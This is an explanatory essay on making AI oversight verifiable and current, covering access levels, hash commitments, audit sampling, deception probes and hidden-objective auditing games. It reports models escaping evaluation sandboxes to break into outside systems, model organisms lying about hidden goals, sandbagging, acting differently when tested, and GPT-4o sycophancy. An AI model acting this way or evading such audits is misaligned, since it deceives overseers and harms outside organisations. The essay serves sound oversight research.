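# Dynamic, verifiable oversight of AI systems

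## What AI oversight is and why it needs checking

AI oversight is the supervision of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people or organizations who can detect problems and have them corrected. The overseers may be the company's own staff, a regulator, an outside auditor or a customer. The developer supplies most of what they know about the most capable systems, such as which tests it ran before release, how the model scored and which safeguards are switched on. Oversight is verifiable when someone other than the developer can check this information, and dynamic when the checks change as the system changes.

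When a developer announces that a new model has passed its safety tests, readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the company tested the version it released, how many attempts it made, or whether it left out a bad result. An outsider with more access can check more. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and gave an unredacted copy to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But METR also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it based part of its confidence on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. The public still has to take some of this on trust. METR's *Updated Review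 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that another Anthropic report relies substantially on evidence the company has not published.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses timing and level to distinguish oversight from control, which people often treat as synonyms. Control acts directly on the system, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Examples are a programmed limit, a sandbox that keeps a model off the internet, and an operator with a shutdown switch. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, where people monitor the system and its controls. It mostly finds failures, repairs them, or gives someone a reason to avoid the next one, and it prevents harm only by triggering a control. Under this distinction, red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses,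 is oversight, while fixing those weaknesses is control.

Whether someone is controlling a system or overseeing it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector is part of the control if the line and inspector count as one system, but oversees the line if they count as two. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight more broadly, as monitoring plus intervening. Their definition includes the radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, the developer who watches for a slow decline in the model's performance across thousands of patients, and the compliance officer who can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

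Overseers are useful only if they can detect failures, according to Manheim and Homewood. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers also need the power to act, and warn that giving them responsibility without that power creates only an illusion of human control.

So the oversight itself needs checking. Manheim and Homewood argue that saying there is a human in the loop does not show that anyone is meaningfully supervising the system. The developer has to provide documents that outsiders can review, which name the risk, explain how the human would notice a failure in time, and list the ways the arrangement could break down. Such an argument can also stop holding when the system is used differently. Their example is a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take the wheel in heavy rain. If the same car is used to transport children, the plan fails even though the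 software hasn't changed.

### Provers, verifiers and access

Research on checking such statements uses two terms from cryptography. The prover makes a claim and must support it, and the verifier checks it. Checking can be easy in mathematics. In the opinion piece *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who heads the company Axiomatic AI, points to ten open problems that an OpenAI model solved with machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. A company's claim that it tested its model properly doesn't come with a proof that others can check in this way.

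*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on the training of large models. It assumes that the prover, the party whose compliance is being checked, may gain by breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. If the prover can pick or edit what the verifier sees, a cheating prover can hand over the same files as an honest one. Verification therefore means checking a claim against evidence that the party making the claim cannot freely choose or alter. The prover may be a company and the verifier its government, or both may be governments, as in the START treaties that Shavit cites. Under those treaties, Russia let the United States inspect its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the Americans were keeping to the same limits.

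How much a verifier can establish depends on its access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the usual categories of access from software testing to AI. These categories refer to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its behaviour. Activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and gradients measure how its results would shift if the weights changed slightly.

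| Access | What the verifier sees | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its own choosing | Run test questions; try by hand to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word or some activations | Use those probabilities to search for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to train the model further | Search for failures with gradients; study internal mechanisms; bring out dormant abilities by extra training |
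| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, results of internal tests | Examine the developer's methods and data; design better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other levels, since it concerns the developer's records and not the model. Black-box testing is weak partly because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so a failure that only a rare phrase triggers may never show up. It is also weak because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

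They found in January 2024 that voluntary outside audits of leading models had, as far as the public knew, involved black-box access and limited documentation. Two years later, things had improved somewhat. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators had seen models' written reasoning and had worked to longer deadlines. But access was still inconsistent, and evaluators often received information they could not verify and had only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

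Charnock and colleagues propose describing an evaluator's access by what it can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how long it has. Their lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for releases with a marked jump in capability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for step-changes in capability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Developers have real reasons to limit access, including theft of the weights, leaks of trade secrets, and the staff time that outside evaluations take. One partial remedy is an interface that lets the evaluator run white-box analyses without being able to copy the weights.

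The labels are not quite standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's internals. A business running somebody else's model usually has this level of access. An outside regulator called in after an incident typically has only black-box access and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more.

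### Hashes and commitments

Some evidence is too valuable for a prover to hand over. A hash partly solves this problem. It is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from any piece of data, and even a slight change to the data produces a very different hash. Under SHA-256, a common procedure, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless they can guess what the file contains.

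This lets a prover make a commitment. For example, on 1 March a developer sends a regulator the hash of the model file it is about to test. The regulator learns almost nothing about the model from the hash. In June an inspector visits the developer, computes the hash of the file on the premises and compares it with the one sent in March. If the hashes match, the file is the one from March. They will differ if the developer has since swapped in a better-behaved model.

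A hash alone does not hide data that is easy to guess. If the developer commits to a single word, "passed" or "failed", the regulator can hash both words and see which result matches. The developer therefore attaches a long random number to the word before hashing, and later reveals both.

A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the prover made the commitment, but not that the data was accurate then or that the developer ran its tests on that data. Verification designs have to check those two things by other means. In Shavit's design, AI chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, and the developer would have to match the hash of each snapshot to a record of the training that produced it. The two sides would then check that repeating the recorded training leads to the same weights.

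### Where the agenda came from

The effort to make claims about AI checkable goes back to a workshop in April 2019. By then, technology companies had adopted many statements of ethical principle, but these were not binding, and outsiders could hardly compare them with what the companies did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the report that grew out of the workshop, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof. The model was aviation, where passengers rely on an infrastructure of technology, law and institutions rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

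*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* makes ten recommendations, grouped into institutions, software and hardware. The institutional ones include outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of incidents among developers. The software ones include audit trails, which are records of how a system was built and used, and research into how models work internally. The hardware ones include secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. The paper also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers behave responsibly. Governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

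By 2024, some AI laws set requirements that regulators had no tools to verify. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the techniques then available. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. But no method existed for verifying that someone was training a large model, so in practice the rule depended on developers reporting themselves. A law can also require disclosure, as California's SB 53 does by making large developers publish their safety frameworks, without settling who checks what they disclose.

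In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) call the missing work "technical AI governance", meaning technical analysis and tool-building that support the rules and institutions governing AI. They sort unsolved problems by what an overseer needs to be able to do (assess, gain access, verify, secure, turn goals into working requirements, monitor the field) and by what the work applies to (data, computing power, models or deployment). The problems under verification include "verifiable audits" and "verification of dynamic systems". Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools they discuss hypothetical and do not claim that they can be built. A summary by the policy institute interface, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describes the use of hardware for verification as largely unproven.

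Between 2024 and 2026, researchers worked on several of these problems, including cryptographic proofs about models and ways for governments to verify one another's use of AI chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the 2020 report, returns to that report's first recommendation. It proposes outside audits that would end developers' practice of "checking their own homework".

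A second line of work, adaptive regulation, comes from the study of regulation in general and concerns how to write rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. It is relevant to the first because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that these changes can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff had detected the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but they did not know which model was behind it and had no access to the records that would have identified it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into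 Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broken in to steal the test's solutions. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and when OpenAI realised its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

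Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed, and might never have found out if the company had kept quiet. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning the fit between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions. The models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them with internet access, and they mistook real targets for part of the exercise.

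Six weeks later, Anthropic corrected both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Researchers also re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behavior as involving biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

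Anthropic made these corrections itself, so they are weak evidence of what an outside verifier would have caught. They are better evidence that a developer's first account can be wrong without any intent to deceive. The fourth incident surfaced only because the company was preparing records for someone else to read. By contrast, the incident with Claude Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August arose in the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so an outside body could report on the model's conduct from a test it had run.

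METR has to work from what Anthropic provides for the four earlier incidents. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

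## What makes a claim about an AI system checkable

What METR can establish from Anthropic's transcripts depends on exactly what the company has claimed, whether it could have left any out, and how likely METR would be to notice. The same factors matter when checking any other claim about an AI system.

### Turning a vague claim into a checkable one

If a developer's safety framework says "we monitor our models", nobody could show the claim to be false, because it covers both an engineer who glances at a log once a month and a program that scans every action the models take. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asks for falsifiable claims. To make this one falsifiable, the developer has to name the models, the period, the activity and the standard. For example, a single unscored action in February would disprove the claim that "from 1 January to 31 March 2027, an automated monitor scored every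 action that our coding agents took on company servers, and an employee reviewed every action scoring above 80 within a day."

The developer also has to give up control of the evidence. If it chooses which fifty log entries to show an auditor, it can leave out the bad ones. It could instead commit to each day's log by sending the auditor a hash at midnight, and let the auditor choose weeks later which entries to open.

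The access the auditor needs depends on the claim. The logs are enough to check that the monitor gave every action a score. To find out whether those scores help identify harmful actions, the auditor would have to run the monitor on actions already known to be harmful and count how many it flags. If the developer had made a claim about what its models are trying to do, the auditor might not be able to verify it from any quantity of logs.

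A company that picks its auditor, pays it and sets the passing mark can pass without improving anything. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a pilot scheme in which the verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds before the evaluation. The developer and the verifier may agree on stricter thresholds but not on looser ones, and the verifier publishes a report whether or not the evaluation supports the claim.

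The auditor should also be able to say how likely its checks were to find a violation of a given size, because an auditor that reports finding nothing could have run ten checks or ten thousand. A false claim also has to have consequences for the developer, such as a fine, a lost contract or an embarrassing report, because otherwise the developer has little reason to care whether anyone catches it.

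These measures make the developer's claim about monitoring checkable. The developer commits to its logs every night. Each quarter, an auditor it did not choose opens 3,200 random entries and publishes the result. Any unscored action triggers a penalty that both sides agreed on in advance.

### How many records to check

The number 3,200 comes from a simple formula. Suppose that a share p of the log entries is bad, which here means that the monitor never scored the action. An entry drawn at random is good with probability 1 − p, so k random entries are all good with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one bad entry with probability

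1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this formula for a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. They calculate that 3,200 random checks detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The total number of records drops out, as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the same 3,200 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million. What matters is how rare the bad records are:

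| Share of bad records | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 96% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 27% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | about 300,000 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the share of bad records to get the number of checks needed for 95% confidence. The rule also works in reverse, so if all 3,200 checks come back clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.094% of the records are bad. A log of ten million entries could still contain more than 9,000 bad ones. If the log contains just one disastrous action, the auditor has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of drawing it. Random sampling is therefore useful for detecting a pattern of violations but not for finding a single event.

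The chance of being caught also determines how large a penalty has to be to deter a violation. If a violation is worth $10 million to a company that keeps the money even when caught, and the company expects to be caught with probability 96%, the fine has to exceed about $10.4 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. At 27%, the fine has to exceed about $37 million.

The formula rests on three assumptions. First, the prover must commit to the records before the verifier picks the sample. Otherwise, the prover can repair the chosen entries. Second, the verifier must be able to recognise a bad record. If it recognises only half of them, the effective share of bad records halves, and the 96% in the table falls to 80%. Third, the verifier must rarely flag good records. A check that wrongly flags 1% of good records would produce about 32 false alarms in 3,200 draws, and the auditor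 would have to find the three or so real violations among them.

The remaining assumption is that the log is complete. An auditor cannot find an action that was never logged, however many entries they sample. Cankaya and colleagues try to solve this by tapping every cable between the data centre and the outside world, which works only if someone also watches the building for undeclared cables.

### The audit gap

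Outside verifiers test the leading models mostly under voluntary agreements, so developers largely decide how much access is enough. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access verifiers get this way and the access that laws and standards assume.

Both work at Lexsi Labs, which does research on alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). The lab, formerly called AryaXAI Alignment Labs, is part of Aurionpro, according to JM Financial Services' *Lexsi Labs by Aurionpro launches Orion-MSP and TabTune* (2025). Sankarapu has also headed Arya.ai, another Aurionpro company, which offers tools for explaining what AI models do, according to SiliconIndia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety*. Their employer would therefore benefit if regulators asked for more evidence from inside models, as the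 paper recommends.

Their other term is fragile assurance. A safety claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. One of their examples is the EU AI Act's requirement that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. A developer could formally meet this requirement by providing a picture that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, but the picture doesn't establish that the overseer understands why the system gave that answer.

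Seth and Sankarapu apply the idea to a list of 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards, strategies and voluntary codes from 13 jurisdictions. The other four are there for comparison: an OECD recommendation from 2019, a UN resolution, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, and the AI companies' own safety frameworks. They rank access in a single order, from behavioural (black-box) through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box to "state-embedded", meaning inspection by a government with legal powers. For each instrument they then compare two levels:

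- the access that the instrument's accepted evidence implicitly assumes
- the highest access that four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements

An instrument is green if evaluators have at least the level of access it assumes. It is amber if a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing the gap would require access that verifiers do not have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 instruments are amber and three are red. The UN resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's AI Verify toolkit is even partly green, because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

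The colours depend on judgement more than the rule suggests. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have the same access code, behavioural plus outside-the-box, yet the first is amber and the second red. Eight of the amber instruments assume only behavioural access, which the evaluators have, so by the stated rule they should be green. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have asked what it would take to verify the safety claims behind each instrument, which is a more demanding test than asking what access its accepted evidence assumes. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. They also refer to four red rows, but their table has three.

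The counts are therefore weak evidence, but the mismatch doesn't depend on them. No instrument on the list gives outsiders routine access that could let them determine whether a model has a hidden objective. Regulators may have accepted this knowingly. As Seth and Sankarapu concede, many of these instruments rely on companies documenting a process because nobody can yet verify the outcome, and regulators in other fields do the same.

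### Why good behaviour cannot rule out a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot show in the same way that it has no hidden objective. If a model writes a working computer virus once, it can write one. But a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. Tests also cannot rule out a dangerous capability in this way, because a model may conceal it by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

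The sampling formula works for a committed log because the entries already exist and can't change when the auditor draws them. A model under test is still producing its record. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave badly in ordinary use but never in the tests, and the auditor would then learn no more about ordinary use from three million clean tests than from three thousand.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. A second follows the safe path when it sees guardrails nearly everywhere and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. The two agents make exactly the same moves in the tests.

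The general version is a theorem with three assumptions: the evaluator sees the model in only a finite set of situations, the model's behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested, and two different sets of aims produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. If two models with these different aims would choose each action with the same probability at every step of every test, then each possible test record is as likely from one model as from the other, and no method of reading the records can tell which aims a model has better than guessing.

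The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem does not show that real models behave this way. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, and shows only that such a model can exist. The example is a small Llama model fine-tuned to comply when the prompt makes clear that it is a test and to diverge when the same intent is only implicit.

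A second result in the paper is more useful to someone designing tests. It limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use, according to how much the model can tell about which one it is in:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The left side is the largest possible gap between the probability of any action in testing and its probability in use. The information is measured in nats, and a model needs about 0.69 nats to be certain which of two equally likely situations it is in. If an evaluator disguised its tests so well that the model got only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of that, the gap could still be as much as 10 percentage points. A gap that size would hardly matter for a chatbot's politeness, but it would matter for sabotage. Better disguises still lower the limit on the gap, and tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work are worth more than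 a larger number of tests that it can.

A model's behaviour is some evidence of its aims. A model that hides its aims imperfectly will sometimes slip, so a long clean record makes clumsy concealment less likely. Some people object to Seth and Sankarapu that aviation regulators and makers of medical devices also work with probabilities rather than proof. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions in which an aircraft has to work. Neither is yet true of the most capable AI models. Their reply seems right, and the harder problem is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may decide how to behave during a test.

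### Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and their activations may differ even when their words don't. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested this with two "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them had it and was lying. Someone reading the answers could not have told which model was lying, but a probe of the models' activations could.

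A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. This one predicts whether the model is saying something it believes to be false. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the two denials, the probe scored 0.995. At one fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers.

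Seth and Sankarapu rely on an earlier result from Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the method uses pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, each followed by the beginning of a factual statement. The probe learns to identify which kind of instruction came before from the activations over the last few words. To score a new answer, it averages over all the words in the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of ordinary, harmless answers would trigger it, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers.

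Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying what appeared to be a mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual words across all the harmless answers, but the method called for one average score per answer. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on one test set, in which the model plays a role, from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROC range of 0.96 to 0.999, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. But an auditor has to choose a threshold to raise an alarm, and would report the catch rate.

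There are other reasons to be careful with the original result. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the probes partly react to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. More seriously, it also notes that the deception in the original datasets was visible in the model's answers or written reasoning. A careful reader could have found it without a probe, so the result provides little evidence about a case where the transcripts are identical. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes built with the original prompts perform poorly on a wider variety of deception.

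Any test of a lie detector needs examples where researchers know the model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough such examples of strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to give someone a false belief. They compare the problem to interpreting the behavior of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no intention of misleading her.

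Cooney and colleagues tried to get around this by training 13 model organisms whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. One had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies for which the model's reasoning clearly showed that it believed otherwise. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

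The original probe's median score was 0.85 when the researchers told a model to lie, but only 0.52 on the model organisms. The score of a new probe, trained on the model's answers to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed up there. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

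Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They trained larger probes, which read activations from several layers at once, on about 163,000 labelled conversations. They also added a follow-up question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's output for a "yes" with its output for a "no". The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths in English.

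They suspect that in this last case the probe was right and the label wrong, since the model may not have believed then that it had a hidden goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard these detectors are to evaluate, because someone has to decide whether the probe or the label is correct when they disagree.

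The eighth organism, which the researchers trained themselves, is the most relevant to auditors. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free-tier customers. When asked about its goal in business conversations, it lied, and the probe caught 94% of the lies. It gave the same denial in free-tier conversations, but the probe flagged only 2% of those. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free-tier users "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who talked to the model only as a free user would have found nothing, even with the probe. Looking at activations therefore does not solve the problem that a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

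An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal also needs to know how often the probe misses one. Suppose she initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 10%, and the probe does not flag the model's denial. If the probe catches 94% of lies about hidden goals and wrongly flags 3% of honest denials, the chance falls to about 0.7%. If it catches only 40% of lies about this particular kind of goal, the chance is still about 6%. For a real model, nobody knows which catch rate applies.

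Probes need white-box access, because someone has to read the activations and usually train a separate probe for each model. Seth and Sankarapu are right that outside verifiers don't routinely have this access. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that needs only output probabilities, a form of grey-box access that is far easier to grant. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Across the eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

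### Auditing games for hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu's other main piece of evidence is a blind auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. Cooney and colleagues note that the evidence that the model had this objective is unusually strong, because it also exploited biases it had not practised exploiting. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

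The teams differed partly in what they could access. Seth and Sankarapu write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data, but this comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the data. *AI Deception* (2025) divides such audits into searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activations, and a team that can search the training data may not need to look at activations. With four teams and one model, the game shows that people can find a hidden objective if they have generous access, but not which part of that access they needed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a later game about sandbagging, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

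Researchers can't repeat a game like this with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

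With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many opening fragments, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tools that examined activations did worse overall. They helped with some models but slightly reduced performance on those trained most thoroughly not to confess.

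The agent often failed to use what the tools found. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool found internal features related to competitive programming in that model, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better. The 56 models may be easier to audit than real ones, because their narrow training leaves clear traces, while an objective that emerged gradually over ordinary training might not.

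These results weaken Seth and Sankarapu's case for evidence from inside models, at least as a general rule. They also show that an audit that finds nothing means little unless we know how often it detects behaviours that are present. Even with the best tool, the agent missed 42% of behaviours known to be present. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot scheme accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, not claims that something is absent. For example, a developer could claim that its model refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon, and a verifier could test this with its own questions. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment showing that the refusals fail when particular internal components are disabled, and a comparison of the model before and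 after safety training. The verifier would repeat all of this inside secure hardware, so that it never sees the weights. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, a figure taken from the original Apollo result. They expect probes to be feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests is not feasible for the largest models on present secure hardware.

The claim "This model has no hidden objectives" does not belong in a verifiable oversight scheme. The developer could instead claim that a named outside team, with a stated level of access, searched for hidden objectives for a stated number of days and found none. The developer could also report what share of planted objectives the same team found, using the same methods, when other researchers had planted them in similar models. A verifier can check all of this except whether the planted objectives resemble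 the ones a real model might have.

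## Keeping oversight current as AI systems change

An audit of an AI system can go out of date when the system, the evidence about it, or the standard it has to meet changes. Suppose a developer reports in January that a named outside team searched its model for hidden objectives and found none. By June the report could mislead readers, even though it was accurate in January. The developer may have trained the model further, researchers may have shown that the team's methods miss certain objectives, or the regulator may have decided that models this capable need a longer search.

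A dynamic rule specifies in advance which changes require a finding to be reviewed again, who reviews it, and how officials can revise the standard. A static rule has no such provisions, so it doesn't adapt to changes in AI systems until a legislature or regulator rewrites it.

### What a fixed rule misses

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so if a regulator had approved "GPT-4o" at its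 launch in May 2024, the approval would have covered the sycophantic version and the other major updates of that year.

A rule that every new version must pass the same tests would not have helped either, because the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. The small group of users who tried it also liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff found the problem within three days by watching how the model behaved in ordinary use.

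The evidence about a model can change even when the model does not. METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the system completes half the time. METR estimates this human time from successful human attempts only. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If a rule restricted models with horizons above 20 hours, this correction would move a model measured at 15 hours to between 19 and 22, and the model might become restricted without having changed.

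Tests also become less informative as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models failed. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Under the 20-hour rule, nobody could have told whether the model was over the limit.

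The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations shows how a standard can go out of date. The threshold uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

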